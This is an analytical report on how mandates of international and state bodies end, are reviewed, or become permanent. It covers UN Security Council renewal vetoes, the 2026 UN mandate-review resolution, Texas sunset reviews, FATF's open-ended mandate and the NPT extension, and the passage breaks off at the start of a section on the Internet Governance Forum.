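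No state has a veto outside the Security Council, so ending an unpopular investigation takes more opponents. In 2017 the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states in Geneva, asked a group of experts to examine the war in Yemen. The group found likely war crimes by all sides, including the coalition led by Saudi Arabia. On 7 October 2021 the Council rejected a two-year extension of the group's mandate by 21 votes to 18, with seven abstentions. It was the first time the Council had defeated a draft resolution since its creation in 2006. Saudi Arabia was not a member but lobbied against the text. Bahrain, a Council member that belonged to the coalition, called for the vote.

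The Guatemalan commission had the weakest protection of all. The UN set it up under a treaty with Guatemala to help prosecutors break up criminal networks inside the state, and the two sides renewed it every two years. Its evidence helped bring down President Otto Pérez Molina in 2015. In 2017 the commission and the attorney general asked Congress to lift the immunity of his successor, Jimmy Morales, so they could investigate the financing of his campaign. In August 2018 Morales announced that he would not renew the treaty, and soon afterwards he barred the head of the commission from the country. He tried to end the treaty early in January 2019, but the Constitutional Court blocked him. He could still let it expire, and the commission closed when its term ran out on 3 September 2019.

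### Replacements outside the UN

When a veto blocks a renewal, the majority sometimes creates a substitute in another body where the vetoing state cannot stop it. After the veto on Syria, OPCW members voted by 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let the inspectorate identify those responsible for chemical attacks there. OPCW decisions need two-thirds of the members present and voting, and no member has a veto. The inspectorate set up a new team, which in April 2020 blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in 2017.

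In October 2024 eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, announced a looser substitute for the North Korean panel, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, the issue that had led to the end of the old panel's mandate. Russia cannot end the team's work with a veto. But the team's members are all American allies or partners, whereas the UN panel included Russian and Chinese experts, and no UN resolution obliges other countries to answer its questions. The team therefore has less standing with states outside the group.

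The European Union had already sent about 200 monitors to Georgia in October 2008. They still patrol, but only in territory the Georgian government controls, because the authorities in Abkhazia and South Ossetia do not let them in. The UN observers had worked on both sides of the Abkhaz line.

From 2014 the Security Council allowed UN aid convoys to cross into Syria without the government's consent. This permission ended when Russia vetoed a nine-month extension on 11 July 2023. Russia's own draft, for six months, won two votes. Two days later the Syrian government offered to let the UN use the main crossing, and convoys resumed in September. Aid still reached the north-west, but a government that had besieged opposition areas could now withdraw its permission at any time.

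A replacement is most likely to match the original when another organisation already has the legal power and staff to do the work, as the OPCW did. Peacekeepers are harder to replace because observers have to work on territory that someone else controls.

### Using a deadline to win something else

A state that threatens to block a renewal may care very little about the body concerned. On 30 June 2002 the United States vetoed an extension of the UN mission in Bosnia, which was training and supervising the local police. Thirteen members of the Security Council voted for the extension, and Bulgaria abstained. The United States wanted a guarantee that the International Criminal Court, which was to begin work on 1 July, would not prosecute American peacekeepers, and it had no complaint about the mission itself.

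To gain time, the Council then extended the Bosnian mission by three days, and after that by another twelve. On 12 July it unanimously adopted Resolution 1422, which asked the International Criminal Court to refrain for twelve months from investigating or prosecuting peacekeepers from states that had not joined it. The same day, the Council extended the mission until the end of the year, when a European Union police mission took over.

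The American threat worked because the mission mattered more to the European members than to the United States, and because the threat also applied to every other peacekeeping mission whose mandate would come up that year. But the exemption also had an expiry date. The Council renewed it in June 2003 with 12 votes, while France, Germany and Syria abstained. In June 2004, after photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq had appeared, the United States could not find nine votes. It withdrew its draft, and the exemption expired.

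Russia used the same method on Syrian aid for several years before the permission lapsed. The Council had authorised four crossings in 2014. It cut the number to two after Russia and China vetoed an extension in December 2019, and to one after further vetoes in July 2020. Each time the supporters of the aid accepted a smaller operation rather than none. Russia used the threat of a lapse to shrink the operation itself, whereas in Bosnia the threat was used to win something unrelated, but in both cases the state that minded a lapse least could ask for the most.

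In Western Sahara neither side gave way, possibly because the United States did not much mind a lapse either. The lapse removed a mission that Morocco was glad to see leave, and Washington could still promote the Moroccan plan through its own diplomacy. Russia had prevented the Council from endorsing that plan as the only option.

### Are investigators more exposed than peacekeepers?

Lapses are often said to be rare among peacekeeping operations and common among investigative bodies, though nobody seems to have published a count comparing the two. By a rough count, the UN has run just over seventy peacekeeping operations since 1948, and three of them (about 4 per cent) ended because a renewal failed. These were in Macedonia, Georgia and Western Sahara. Since the 1990s the Security Council has also created about twenty panels and teams to investigate breaches of sanctions or particular crimes.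 Three of those (about 15 per cent), on Syria, Mali and North Korea, ended in the same way.

On these figures, investigative bodies have been roughly four times as likely to lapse as peacekeeping missions. But there were only six lapses, and if both kinds of body had the same underlying risk, at least three of the six would fall among investigative bodies by chance about 11 per cent of the time. The comparison also slightly understates the risk for peacekeeping missions, because some early missions had no end date and so could not lapse.

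Measured per vote rather than per body, failed renewals are rare for both peacekeeping missions and investigative bodies, though probably more common for the latter. Peacekeeping missions have faced at least ten renewal votes a year since 1990, or some 360 in total, and fewer than 1 per cent have failed. Investigative bodies have faced perhaps eight a year since 2000, or about 200 in total, and between 1 and 2 per cent have failed.

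The figures leave out mandates that ended without a failed vote. The Human Rights Council's experts on Ethiopia lost their mandate in October 2023 because no government proposed an extension. The figures also exclude peacekeepers whom a host government asked to leave, as Mali did in 2023. Peacekeepers need the host's continuing consent, so a hostile government can ask them to leave without waiting for a renewal vote.

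Whether an investigative body loses its mandate seems to depend on whom it has offended and who votes. All five investigative bodies in the table had reported on the actor that ended them or on a close ally. But some investigators have accused powerful states and survived. The Security Council's experts on Libya reported in 2020 that Wagner fighters were operating there, and the Council kept renewing their mandate. The Human Rights Council's commission on Syria has accused the Syrian government of war crimes since 2011 and has outlasted that government. Russia had one of the 47 votes in the Human Rights Council.

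### Is a lapse a judgement on conduct?

Governments that end a body usually say it deserved to end. Morocco said MINURSO had failed to monitor the ceasefire. Russia accused the investigators in Syria and the experts on North Korea of bias, and Morales accused the Guatemalan commission of breaking the law. If these explanations were right, a lapse would be a form of accountability in Grant and Keohane's sense, in which a body is held to a standard, judged and penalised.

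When the Security Council fails to renew a mandate, the votes do not show that most members disapproved of the body's work. In the six cases involving peacekeepers and investigators, between 10 and 13 of the 15 members voted for an extension, with an average of 12. A veto reflects the interests of one member, which may or may not include a view of the body's work. China's veto on Macedonia and the American veto on Bosnia had no visible connection to what the peacekeepers had done.

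MINURSO never held the referendum its mandate called for. Security Council Report's *October 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) attributed the mission's limited results to the length of the conflict and the intransigence of the parties. The governments that spoke for the Gulf states in the Assembly cited a strategic review of the mission as a reason to adapt its tasks, and both drafts before the Council would have kept it running. No member proposed ending it that week for poor performance.

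The Yemen vote comes closer to a collective judgement because, abstentions aside, a majority voted against renewing the experts' mandate. But that majority included members of the coalition under investigation and their allies, whom a court would not allow to judge the case.

A body's conduct can affect whether it is renewed, even when it is doing the job the Council gave it. Russia accepted the Syrian investigators after their first findings but ended their mandate when the findings became worse. It turned against the North Korean panel when the panel began to examine Russia's own arms purchases. Investigators who want to be renewed, and know which governments can block it, have a reason to be careful about what they report.

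## What scheduled reviews examine and what they change

A scheduled review is meant to show whether a body did its work well, which a failed renewal vote seldom does, but members can ignore the findings. In March 2026, UN members agreed to include review clauses in all new and renewed mandates, but a mandate will continue regardless of the results of its review. In Texas, by contrast, an agency closes after its review unless the legislature passes a bill to keep it.

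### The parts of a review

| | UN General Assembly mandates, under the 2026 rules | Texas state agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders the review | Members, in the text of each mandate | State law, which gives each agency a date |
| Who conducts it | Mainly the committee or council that created the mandate | A permanent staff working for a commission of legislators |
| Evidence | The Secretary-General's reports and an online registry of mandates | The agency's self-assessment, staff research and public hearings |
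| Criteria | Whether the mandate met its objectives, what impact it had, and how it fits with related mandates (proposed, not yet agreed) | A list in state law, including whether the public still needs the agency |
| Who must respond | Nobody | The legislature |
| If nobody responds | The mandate continues | The agency closes |

In Grant and Keohane's terms, a good review supplies a standard and information. Whether any penalty follows depends on the items in the last two rows of the table.

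Members may skip a review if skipping it has no consequences. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva for their seventh review conference. Procedural disputes kept them from reviewing how states were implementing the convention, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, expressed disappointment, but the convention remains in force. The parties did agree to spend two years drafting an instrument on autonomous weapons. Governments often use scheduled review meetings for whatever they most want to negotiate.

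### Why the UN review of 2005–06 failed

At a September 2005 summit, world leaders called for a review of all UN mandates older than five years. Secretary-General Kofi Annan's staff compiled a list of roughly 9,000 mandates. In his 2006 report, Annan identified four problems: too many reports, overlap between and within UN organs, duplication in the structure for carrying out the work, and too little money for the tasks. Member states then began reviewing the mandates one by one.

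There were too many mandates for members to debate each one. An hour on each of the 9,000, at thirty hours a week, would have taken almost six years. Members also disagreed on which mandates to examine. Many developing countries read the summit's decision as covering only old mandates that had not been renewed in the past five years, which left out most of the active ones. A paper of July 2007, *The Way forward on Mandate Review*, proposed including the renewed mandates and reporting results by the end of July 2008. The effort ended in 2008 with few results.

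At least one government had once wanted each mandate on the list and might still want it. Removing each one required agreement, so a government could keep a mandate in force just by prolonging the discussion.

In 2025, as part of UN80, the reform programme he had launched that March, Secretary-General António Guterres issued a report on how members create, carry out and review mandates in general, rather than on individual mandates. It found that more than 85 per cent of active mandates lack instructions on review or termination. The United Nations was counting resolutions and similar texts cited in budget papers, so the figure does not show what share of UN bodies lacks an end date. About 50 of the citations were to mandates that appeared inactive, including the Millennium Development Goals, whose target date was 2015.

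According to the same report, more than half of the General Assembly's resolutions on recurring subjects since 2010 have been extremely or very similar in wording to earlier ones. The Secretary-General admitted that he had not often used his existing authority to propose outputs for termination, and he suggested that members put expiry clauses in new resolutions.

### What members agreed in Resolution 80/251

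The Assembly adopted a resolution in response on 31 March 2026 by 168 votes to 4. Belarus, Nicaragua, North Korea and Russia voted against, according to the United Nations' *UN General Assembly adopts landmark resolution* (2026). Russia had asked for the vote. Nicaragua objected to the pace of the talks and to what it saw as too much freedom for UN staff in judging mandates. A few days earlier, Russia had tried to amend the text and extend the negotiations by a month, but more than 90 delegations voted to block both attempts, according to *UN80* by the International Service for Human Rights, a campaign group.

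The UN General Assembly's *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026) covers the whole life of a mandate. Anyone proposing a new one must explain its purpose and likely cost in a short concept note. Under paragraph 13, members agree to put review clauses in all new and renewed mandates and to consider review cycles of three to five years. They also promise to look at outcomes and impact rather than only at activities. Retirement clauses, which would end a mandate on a set date or when it has met some condition, are required only "as appropriate". This combination of general review and optional expiry is weaker than what Guterres had suggested.

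Under paragraph 20, a mandate stays valid by default until it has been fully implemented, it expires under its own terms, or members change or retire it, so a bad review alone does not end it. The Assembly named nobody who could declare a mandate "fully implemented". By the end of December 2026, the Secretary-General must identify mandates that are inactive, duplicative or complete, but only so that members can consider them.

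Paragraph 25 takes four kinds of mandate out of the review of existing ones, unless members agree otherwise:

- mandates in the UN Charter;
- mandates that set universal norms, such as those on human rights;
- mandates that create institutions;
- mandates on continuing political situations that affect international peace and security.

According to ISHR, the co-chairs of the negotiations explained that the Human Rights Council as an institution is exempt, while the individual mandates it creates are open to review. The exemption is understandable, because without it a government that disliked an institution could have used the review to reopen the decision that created it. But it means that members will look closely at reports, meetings and programmes and not at the decisions with the largest and longest effects. The exemption refers only to the paragraphs on existing mandates, not to paragraph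 13, so a resolution that creates a new institution should still contain a review clause. New institutions therefore face a review that most old ones do not.

Nothing enforces these reviews. The General Assembly cannot instruct the Security Council, and it only "calls upon" other UN organs to review their own mandates. The Human Rights Council has a poor record of doing so. Limon, who runs a Geneva think tank, calls the review of mandates one of the few failures of the Council's founding period in *It is time for States and other actors*, and notes that the Council has never since reviewed its mandates together. Its regular sessions have grown from ten weeks a year to as many as fifteen. Limon also writes that the Council has not put sunset clauses in its resolutions. This fits much of the Council's business but not all of it, since its experts on Yemen lost their mandate at a renewal vote.

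The workload could become a problem again. If members reviewed all of the nearly 4,000 active mandates every three to five years, they would conduct 800 to 1,300 reviews a year. The true number would be lower because some mandates are exempt and members can review related ones together. ISHR reports that UN staff estimate that carrying out the resolution will cost $1.1 million in 2026 and $1.6 million to $1.7 million a year afterwards. Even if all of the later annual amount went to reviews, it would come to roughly $1,200 to $2,100 for each one.

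### What the working group has delivered

A working group open to all members, co-chaired by the ambassadors of Norway and Jamaica, has until 30 April 2027 to put the resolution into practice. The United Nations' *Ad Hoc Working Group (AHWG)* page lists its deadlines. The co-chairs reported on the first of these at a meeting on 3 September 2026 (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary on the UN80 initiative*, automatic transcript).

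| Task | Deadline | Result by 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Templates, with model review and retirement clauses | End of May 2026 | Sent to members on 29 May |
| Consider the Secretary-General's review of the reports he has to write | End of July 2026 | Discussed on 16 July |
| Criteria for renewing, merging or retiring Assembly mandates | End of August 2026 | In a co-chairs' report of 14 August, which the group had not yet discussed |
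| A method for reviewing existing Assembly mandates | End of August 2026 | In the same report |
| Options for reviewing related mandates together | Mid-December 2026 | Not yet due |
| Help UN staff develop the registry of mandates | Mid-February 2027 | Not yet due |
| Consider the list of inactive, duplicative or completed mandates | End of March 2027 | Not yet due |

The group met its first two deadlines in full, but it met the August deadlines only by producing a document. The co-chairs acknowledged this, calling their report a further step rather than a concluded outcome. At the start of October, the United Nations list of the group's meetings still showed none after 16 July.

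They also got this far by making everything voluntary. Governments may adapt the model clauses or write their own. The criteria are guidance, and no single criterion decides what happens to a mandate. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, welcomed the report because it was not prescriptive. The clearest saving so far is in paperwork. Guterres said changes to his reports could cut about 700,000 words in 2026 if his staff made them all. Proposals to merge particular reports must wait until each mandate next comes up in its own committee.

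The argument over criteria shows why members prefer guidance. According to the United Nations transcript of a meeting in June, Brazil's representative warned against judging mandates by their relevance, because there would probably be "193 views on the relevance of any given mandate" and the group would repeat the failure of twenty years earlier. The least developed countries argued at the same meeting that a mandate without enough money should get more money rather than be retired. They have a point, because in 2024 the Assembly ordered new activities "within existing resources" in more than 15 per cent of its resolutions. If members then judge those activities by their results, they may end a programme for failing to do work they never funded.

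The co-chairs dropped relevance from their three core criteria, which appear in the table at the start of this section. They now want groups of volunteer governments to try out the method. New Zealand has offered to review the disability resolutions with their other sponsors, and Jamaica those on tourism. Volunteers will bring mandates they are already willing to merge, so these trials will provide little evidence about mandates that governments are fighting over.

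Whether the promises change ordinary resolutions depends on the Assembly's six main committees, which began their yearly work in October. The Center on International Cooperation's *Walk the Talk* (2026) calls this the first real test. It recommends that the six chairs declare at the start that the resolution applies to every draft, and that ambassadors include the same message in their instructions, because junior delegates will not drop a familiar paragraph on their own authority.

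Larger changes came through other parts of UN80. On 3 September the Assembly voted to merge the UN's staff college with its training and research institute. A week earlier, the board that oversees several UN development agencies had declined to recommend two bigger mergers, including one between the population fund and the women's agency. The Secretariat's 2026 budget cut its posts by 21 per cent. In each case, either a body had to decide on a specific proposal or there was too little money to continue as before, and a review clause alone creates neither situation.

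### How Texas reviews an agency

Texas has reviewed its agencies on a fixed cycle since the late 1970s. Its Sunset Advisory Commission has twelve members: five senators, five members of the House of Representatives and two members of the public. The review takes place before the legislature's session in the year the agency is due to close, and runs as follows:

1. The agency writes a report on its own work, including the problems it sees.
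2. The commission's staff study the agency for several months, talk to the people it regulates or serves, and publish their findings and recommendations.
3. The commission holds a public hearing and votes on each recommendation.
4. Its staff draft a bill that continues the agency with the agreed changes, or let the agency close.
5. The legislature passes the bill, changes it or rejects it.
6. If the agency survives, staff later check whether it has made the changes.

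State law lists the questions for the review, including whether the agency has achieved its objectives, whether less restrictive regulation would protect the public as well, whether its work overlaps with that of other agencies, how quickly it handles complaints, and what federal money the state would lose by closing it. These questions cover the need for the agency as well as its performance. Reviews of UN mandates may come to examine need, but governments are much more comfortable with reviews of performance.

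The commission has carried out about 500 reviews. By the commission's count, the legislature had abolished more than 90 agencies by the early 2020s, but in about half of these cases another agency took over the work. Most agencies survive with changes, and the commission reports that legislators adopt about 80 per cent of its recommendations.

The Texas commission also claims savings and extra revenue of about $1 billion since the early 1980s, or close to $20 for every dollar it has spent. Over forty years, that is about $25 million a year, less than 0.03 per cent of what Texas now spends annually. The commission estimates the savings itself, usually when a bill passes, and nobody can observe what the legislature would have done without the commission. The figures are good evidence that the process pays for itself but weak evidence that it restrains government as a whole.

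### When the deadline itself causes trouble

Legislators sometimes use a closing date as leverage in unrelated disputes. In 2017 the Texas legislature adjourned without extending five agencies, including the board that licenses doctors. Nobody had proposed ending medical licensing, but the extension had become a bargaining chip in a dispute between the two chambers over property taxes and which bathrooms transgender people could use. The legislature extended the agencies that summer in a special session called by the governor. The United States had similarly used the renewal of the Bosnian mission as leverage in 2002.

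Two years later legislators could not agree whether to move the plumbing regulator into a larger licensing department, and the bill to continue the regulator failed. Governor Greg Abbott kept the board operating by executive order, arguing that Texas still needed plumbers to rebuild after Hurricane Harvey. The legislature renewed it in 2021.

Repeated reviews of a powerful agency can also fail to bring about the changes that reviewers recommend. The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates oil and gas but no longer railroads, was reviewed for the legislative sessions of 2011, 2013 and 2017. In the first two, the legislature failed to pass the main bill and instead extended the agency for a short term, much as the Security Council does with a technical rollover. It passed a bill in 2017, but without the name change that the reviewers had recommended.

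### What happened in other states

Colorado passed the first state sunset law. Its first round of reviews covered 13 agencies and, by accounts from the time, cost the state about $200,000, but legislators closed only three small bodies, whose combined budgets came to less than $7,000 a year. Colorado kept the system, and staff in its Department of Regulatory Agencies still review licensing boards, many of which belong to the same department, to assess whether the public needs protection from the occupation each board licenses.

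Other states abandoned sunset review. North Carolina ended its programme in 1981, four years after starting it. Florida repealed its law in the 1990s, brought back a version in 2006 and dropped that in 2011. Minnesota set up a commission modelled on the Texas one in 2011 and abolished it two years later. A review takes about as much work for a small board as for a large one, and the boards that came up for review were often tiny, so legislators spent long hours on bodies that few voters had heard of.

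Comparisons across states agree fairly well on what the laws do. A 1982 count by Common Cause suggested that legislators had closed roughly one in five of the agencies reviewed, altered about a third and re-created the rest with little change. Most of the closed agencies were minor or dormant. Richard Kearney's 1990 survey of the states in *Public Administration Review* found that the main benefits were better-run agencies and closer legislative oversight, with closures a lesser result.

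Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons, writing in the US government's *Monthly Labor Review* in 2015, found only eight cases in forty years in which a state had stopped licensing an occupation. Sunset reviewers had recommended ending licences more often than that, but the licensed workers lobbied to keep them and legislators usually agreed. The expiry dates forced legislators to vote on each licence but did not make them more willing to end it.

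### What the expiry date adds to a review

In Texas, the main effect of the expiry date seems to be that more of the commission's recommendations are adopted. An agency survives only if a bill to continue it passes, so its supporters will accept reforms in that bill that they would otherwise oppose. Legislators adopt about four in five of the commission's recommendations, while only 15 to 20 per cent of all the bills they introduce in a session become law. The figures are not strictly comparable, because members introduce many bills they do not expect to pass and the commission has already removed its least popular ideas. But the gap is large, and the need to pass the continuation bill is a plausible reason for it.

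The expiry date also gives the agency's officials a reason to answer the reviewers' letters, because they know a renewal bill must pass by then. It sets a deadline for legislators to deal with the findings, whereas a UN report can sit on an agenda for years.

These benefits come from the review and the expiry date together. The states had both and still differed widely, and Texas stood out mostly because it had permanent staff and each review ended with a draft bill. The Security Council's missions have expiry dates but no similar review process, apart from the occasional strategic review, and members have often renewed them with few changes. Resolution 80/251 provides for a review but sets no expiry date. No study has compared similar bodies reviewed with and without an expiry date, so how much the date adds on its own remains a matter of judgement.

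### How far state evidence applies to international bodies

An American legislature decides by majority and the agency under review has no vote, whereas in an international body the states under inspection may have a vote or even a veto. The danger of deadlock is therefore greater than evidence from Texas suggests. Fewer reforms would probably pass, too, because a permanent member that dislikes a recommendation can insist on removing it as a condition of renewal.

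An expiring body is easier to save inside a state than internationally. When the Texas legislature failed to renew agencies in 2017 and 2019, the governor could recall it or issue an order, and the law gave each closing agency up to a year to finish its business. No official could extend the mandate in Western Sahara once the Council had failed to act. If Texas closes an agency, another department, a court or the federal government can usually take over its remaining work, but international bodies often exist because nobody else can do theirs.

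The reviewers also have different powers. The Texas commission's staff can examine an agency's files, and the same legislature that employs them created the agency. UN reviewers depend on what governments let them see, and they write for governments that may not want to know what they find.

The administrative lessons carry over better because they do not depend on majority voting. They are to review few bodies at a time, pay a permanent staff, publish findings before the decision, and give decision-makers a draft text. Texas has only about eleven reviews due a year, far fewer than the UN.

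## How temporary bodies become permanent

Members can also remove the end date from a mandate, as ministers did in 2019 for the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the anti-money-laundering body. States did the same for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and for the Internet Governance Forum, a UN discussion forum, in 2025. In Bosnia, the governments that oversee the peace settlement set two closing dates for their office, dropped both and have not set another.

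### FATF's fixed terms

The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at its Paris summit in July 1989. According to FATF's *Financial Action Task Force 30 Years* (2019), it began with 16 members, who were to study how criminals laundered money and propose countermeasures. They agreed forty recommendations within a year and in 1991 began checking one another's compliance, which gave them a reason to keep FATF because the checks had to continue.

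| Decision | Term | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | One year, to write a report | |
| 1990 | One more year | Members turned to carrying out the recommendations |
| 1991 | Five years, with a review after three | Monitoring of members began |
| 1994 | Until 1999 | |
| 1998 | Until 2004 | Plan for a worldwide network of regional bodies |
| 2004 | Until the end of 2012 | |
| 2012 | Until the end of 2020 | Financing of weapons of mass destruction added |
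| 2019 | No end date | Ministers to meet every two years |

FATF's members could widen its task between renewals. They added terrorist financing mid-term, soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Only the 2012 addition coincided with a renewal.

FATF's power over outsiders also grew between renewals. In 2000 it began to name governments that did not cooperate. The first list had 15 names, including Russia, which became a member three years later. FATF's president, Marshall Billingslea, said in a speech that by early 2019 it had publicly identified 69 jurisdictions with serious weaknesses, 55 of which had since made the necessary reforms (FATF 2019).

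FATF now keeps two lists. Countries on the "grey list" have promised to fix weaknesses by an agreed date. The "black list" consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks for extra checks on business with all three and for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, as National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains. The lists do not bind banks directly, but banks use them to judge risk.

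In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that being put on the FATF grey list reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. Some of that drop may reflect other problems in the listed countries. Côte d'Ivoire, which is not a FATF member, was on the list from October 2024 to October 2026. According to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026), foreign banks may respond to such a listing by examining transactions more closely, which makes them slower and more expensive.

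### Why ministers dropped the end date

On 12 April 2019 the ministers of FATF's members met in Washington and made FATF's mandate open-ended. They said that money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons proliferation were enduring threats that needed a sustained political commitment, and that FATF had already evolved from a temporary forum into a lasting organisation. FATF (2019) repeated both reasons in its announcement and its anniversary history.

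The first reason would have applied equally well in 1989, and it supports a permanent effort against dirty money but not necessarily a permanent FATF. The second reason was a result of thirty years of renewals, yet ministers used it as grounds for ending them. They gave no example of an end date causing harm.

There was a practical case for making FATF's mandate permanent, though, because its evaluations of countries take years and it does a follow-up assessment in the fifth year after the main one. A country that FATF evaluated in 2018 would be due for its follow-up in 2023, more than two years after the mandate was set to end.

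The end date had not brought ministers together often either. They had last set priorities in 2012, and Billingslea told them that a review was long overdue. He proposed that they meet every four years, but they chose to meet every two.

### What the ministers have decided since

Under FATF's *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), ministers have met every two years since 2022 to set priorities and to "review, as necessary, this Mandate". Nothing requires them to ask whether FATF should continue. The mandate creates no legal rights or obligations, so they could close FATF without amending a treaty. But its members work by consensus, so they would have to agree to close it, whereas until 2019 they had to agree to keep it.

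| Meeting | Main decisions |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2022 | Priorities for two years: a stronger regional network, openness about who owns companies, recovery of criminal assets, digital finance and stable funding |
| 18 April 2024 | More core funding, more frequent evaluations, and better criteria for identifying the countries that pose the greatest threat |
| 17 April 2026 | A focus on fraud, and on putting most effort where the risk is greatest; next meeting in 2028 |

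The meetings do have consequences. In October 2026 FATF's plenary, the regular meeting of its members' officials, responded to the April declaration by agreeing to speed up enforcement of FATF's standards on cryptocurrencies and similar assets, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

But officials make most of the decisions before the ministers meet. The FATF plenary approved the priorities for 2026 to 2028 in February and then sent them to ministers for endorsement, according to The Tribune's *Fraud fight tops FATF agenda as global network meets in Mexico City*. EU governments authorised the European Commission to sign the declaration on 9 April, eight days before the ministers met (Council of the European Union's *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2026)).

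As far as the published record shows, ministers have not used the meetings to assess the mandate itself. In the *Declaration of the Ministers of the Financial Action Task Force* (2022), they called FATF "a permanent body" and went on to its priorities. The 2024 declaration of the same title mentions the open-ended mandate only in passing, and the announcement of the *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force* (2026) does not mention a review of the mandate.

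### Whom FATF answers to

The mandate makes FATF accountable to its ministers, and its president reports to them every year. By Grant and Keohane's test, the ministers now have more regular occasions to judge its work than before 2019, but they have given up their heaviest sanction, which was to let FATF lapse. They probably lost little, since there is no sign that any government seriously threatened to do so, and they can still withhold money or replace officers. On balance, FATF has become slightly more answerable to its members.

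The change made much less difference to non-members. About 200 jurisdictions have committed to FATF's standards, but only its 40 members set them. The others take part through nine regional bodies, whose representatives may attend plenary meetings but do not count towards the consensus. These bodies also attend the ministerial meetings, as MENAFATF (2026), the body for the Middle East and North Africa, reported in April. FATF sometimes lists its own members, including Türkiye in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, but those governments had a seat when members wrote the rules.

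An end date never gave non-members a vote. At most, it gave them a chance to ask a friendly member to hold out for changes, but they have since won some changes without an end date. After the ministers' promise of 2024, FATF changed its criteria so that the poorest countries normally face review only if they pose a significant risk. In October 2026 it agreed to tailor its assessments to countries with weak administrations, according to The Tribune. Its president, Giles Thomson, said that 84 per cent of the results FATF and its partners had assessed in the least developed countries showed low effectiveness (*FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*).

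Charities have also had some success. FATF revised its rules on terrorist financing, which governments had used as a pretext to restrict charities. In each of these cases the members chose to listen. A listed country that thinks FATF has treated it unfairly still has no outside court or panel to appeal to.

Members of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) have been able to discipline one another without an expiry date on its mandate. FATF suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

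### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Its members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Article X required a conference after 25 years to decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to continue the treaty indefinitely or extend it for one or more fixed periods. It did not specify what would happen if none of these options won a majority.

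The conference met in New York in April and May 1995. The nuclear powers and their allies wanted an indefinite extension and had gathered enough support to win a vote. Some non-aligned states, led by Indonesia, preferred a series of 25-year terms, because each new decision would let them press the nuclear powers on disarmament. The president of the conference, the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, wanted to avoid a vote that would expose a large minority against the treaty's permanence. He put together a package that the parties adopted without a vote on 11 May. In return for indefinite extension, it offered:

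- a review conference every five years, with preparatory meetings in at least three of the years between, and a duty to look at future steps as well as past conduct;
- a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996;
- early negotiations to ban the production of nuclear material for weapons;
- determined efforts by the nuclear powers to reduce their arsenals;
- a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

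States finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never come into force. Negotiations on nuclear material have not begun, and the Middle East has no nuclear-weapon-free zone. Arsenals are much smaller than in 1995, but the nine nuclear-armed states still had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

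The review conferences did meet, though a year of the pandemic and its aftermath delayed one of them:

| Conference | Result |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Agreed document, with 13 steps towards disarmament |
| 2005 | No agreement |
| 2010 | Agreed document, with a 64-point action plan |
| 2015 | No agreement: the United States objected to a proposed conference on the Middle East zone |
| 2022 | No agreement: Russia objected to wording on the Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupied |
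| 2026 | No agreement: dispute over Iran |

Diplomats from 130 states talked for four weeks at the 2026 NPT Review Conference. On 22 May its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that he would not put the eight-page draft forward. An important obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on naming Iran, while Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Geo News reported that negotiators had already deleted a direct call for new American–Russian arms talks and any mention of North Korea's programme.

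Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The Russian foreign ministry did not consider the lack of a document at the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference a tragedy, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026). The treaty still binds its parties, but they continue to disagree over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy (Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*).

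The review conferences had a mixed record even before the treaty lost its end date in 1995, so that loss probably does not fully explain the later failures. Two of the four conferences before 1995 produced an agreed declaration, compared with two of the six since. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the last three deadlocks each concerned a single regional issue, and another extension vote would not have settled the disputes over Ukraine or Iran.

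The doubters did make a poor trade in one respect, because they gave up a majority vote on the extension for a review procedure in which their opponents have a veto. A large enough group of non-nuclear states could have chosen a shorter extension. The agreed document of a review conference needs everyone's consent, so each nuclear power can block criticism of its own record.

A second 25-year term would have ended in 2020, when the parties postponed their review conference because of the pandemic. They would probably have renewed the treaty, since nearly all of them value it and no single state could have blocked renewal. It is hard to say whether the decision would have left them with a renewed commitment to the treaty or a new dispute over it when the war in Ukraine began.

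### The Internet Governance Forum

The Internet Governance Forum brings governments, companies, engineers and campaigners together every year to discuss how the internet should work. It makes no binding decisions. A UN summit created it in 2005 with a five-year term, and the General Assembly renewed it for five years in 2010 and for ten in 2015.

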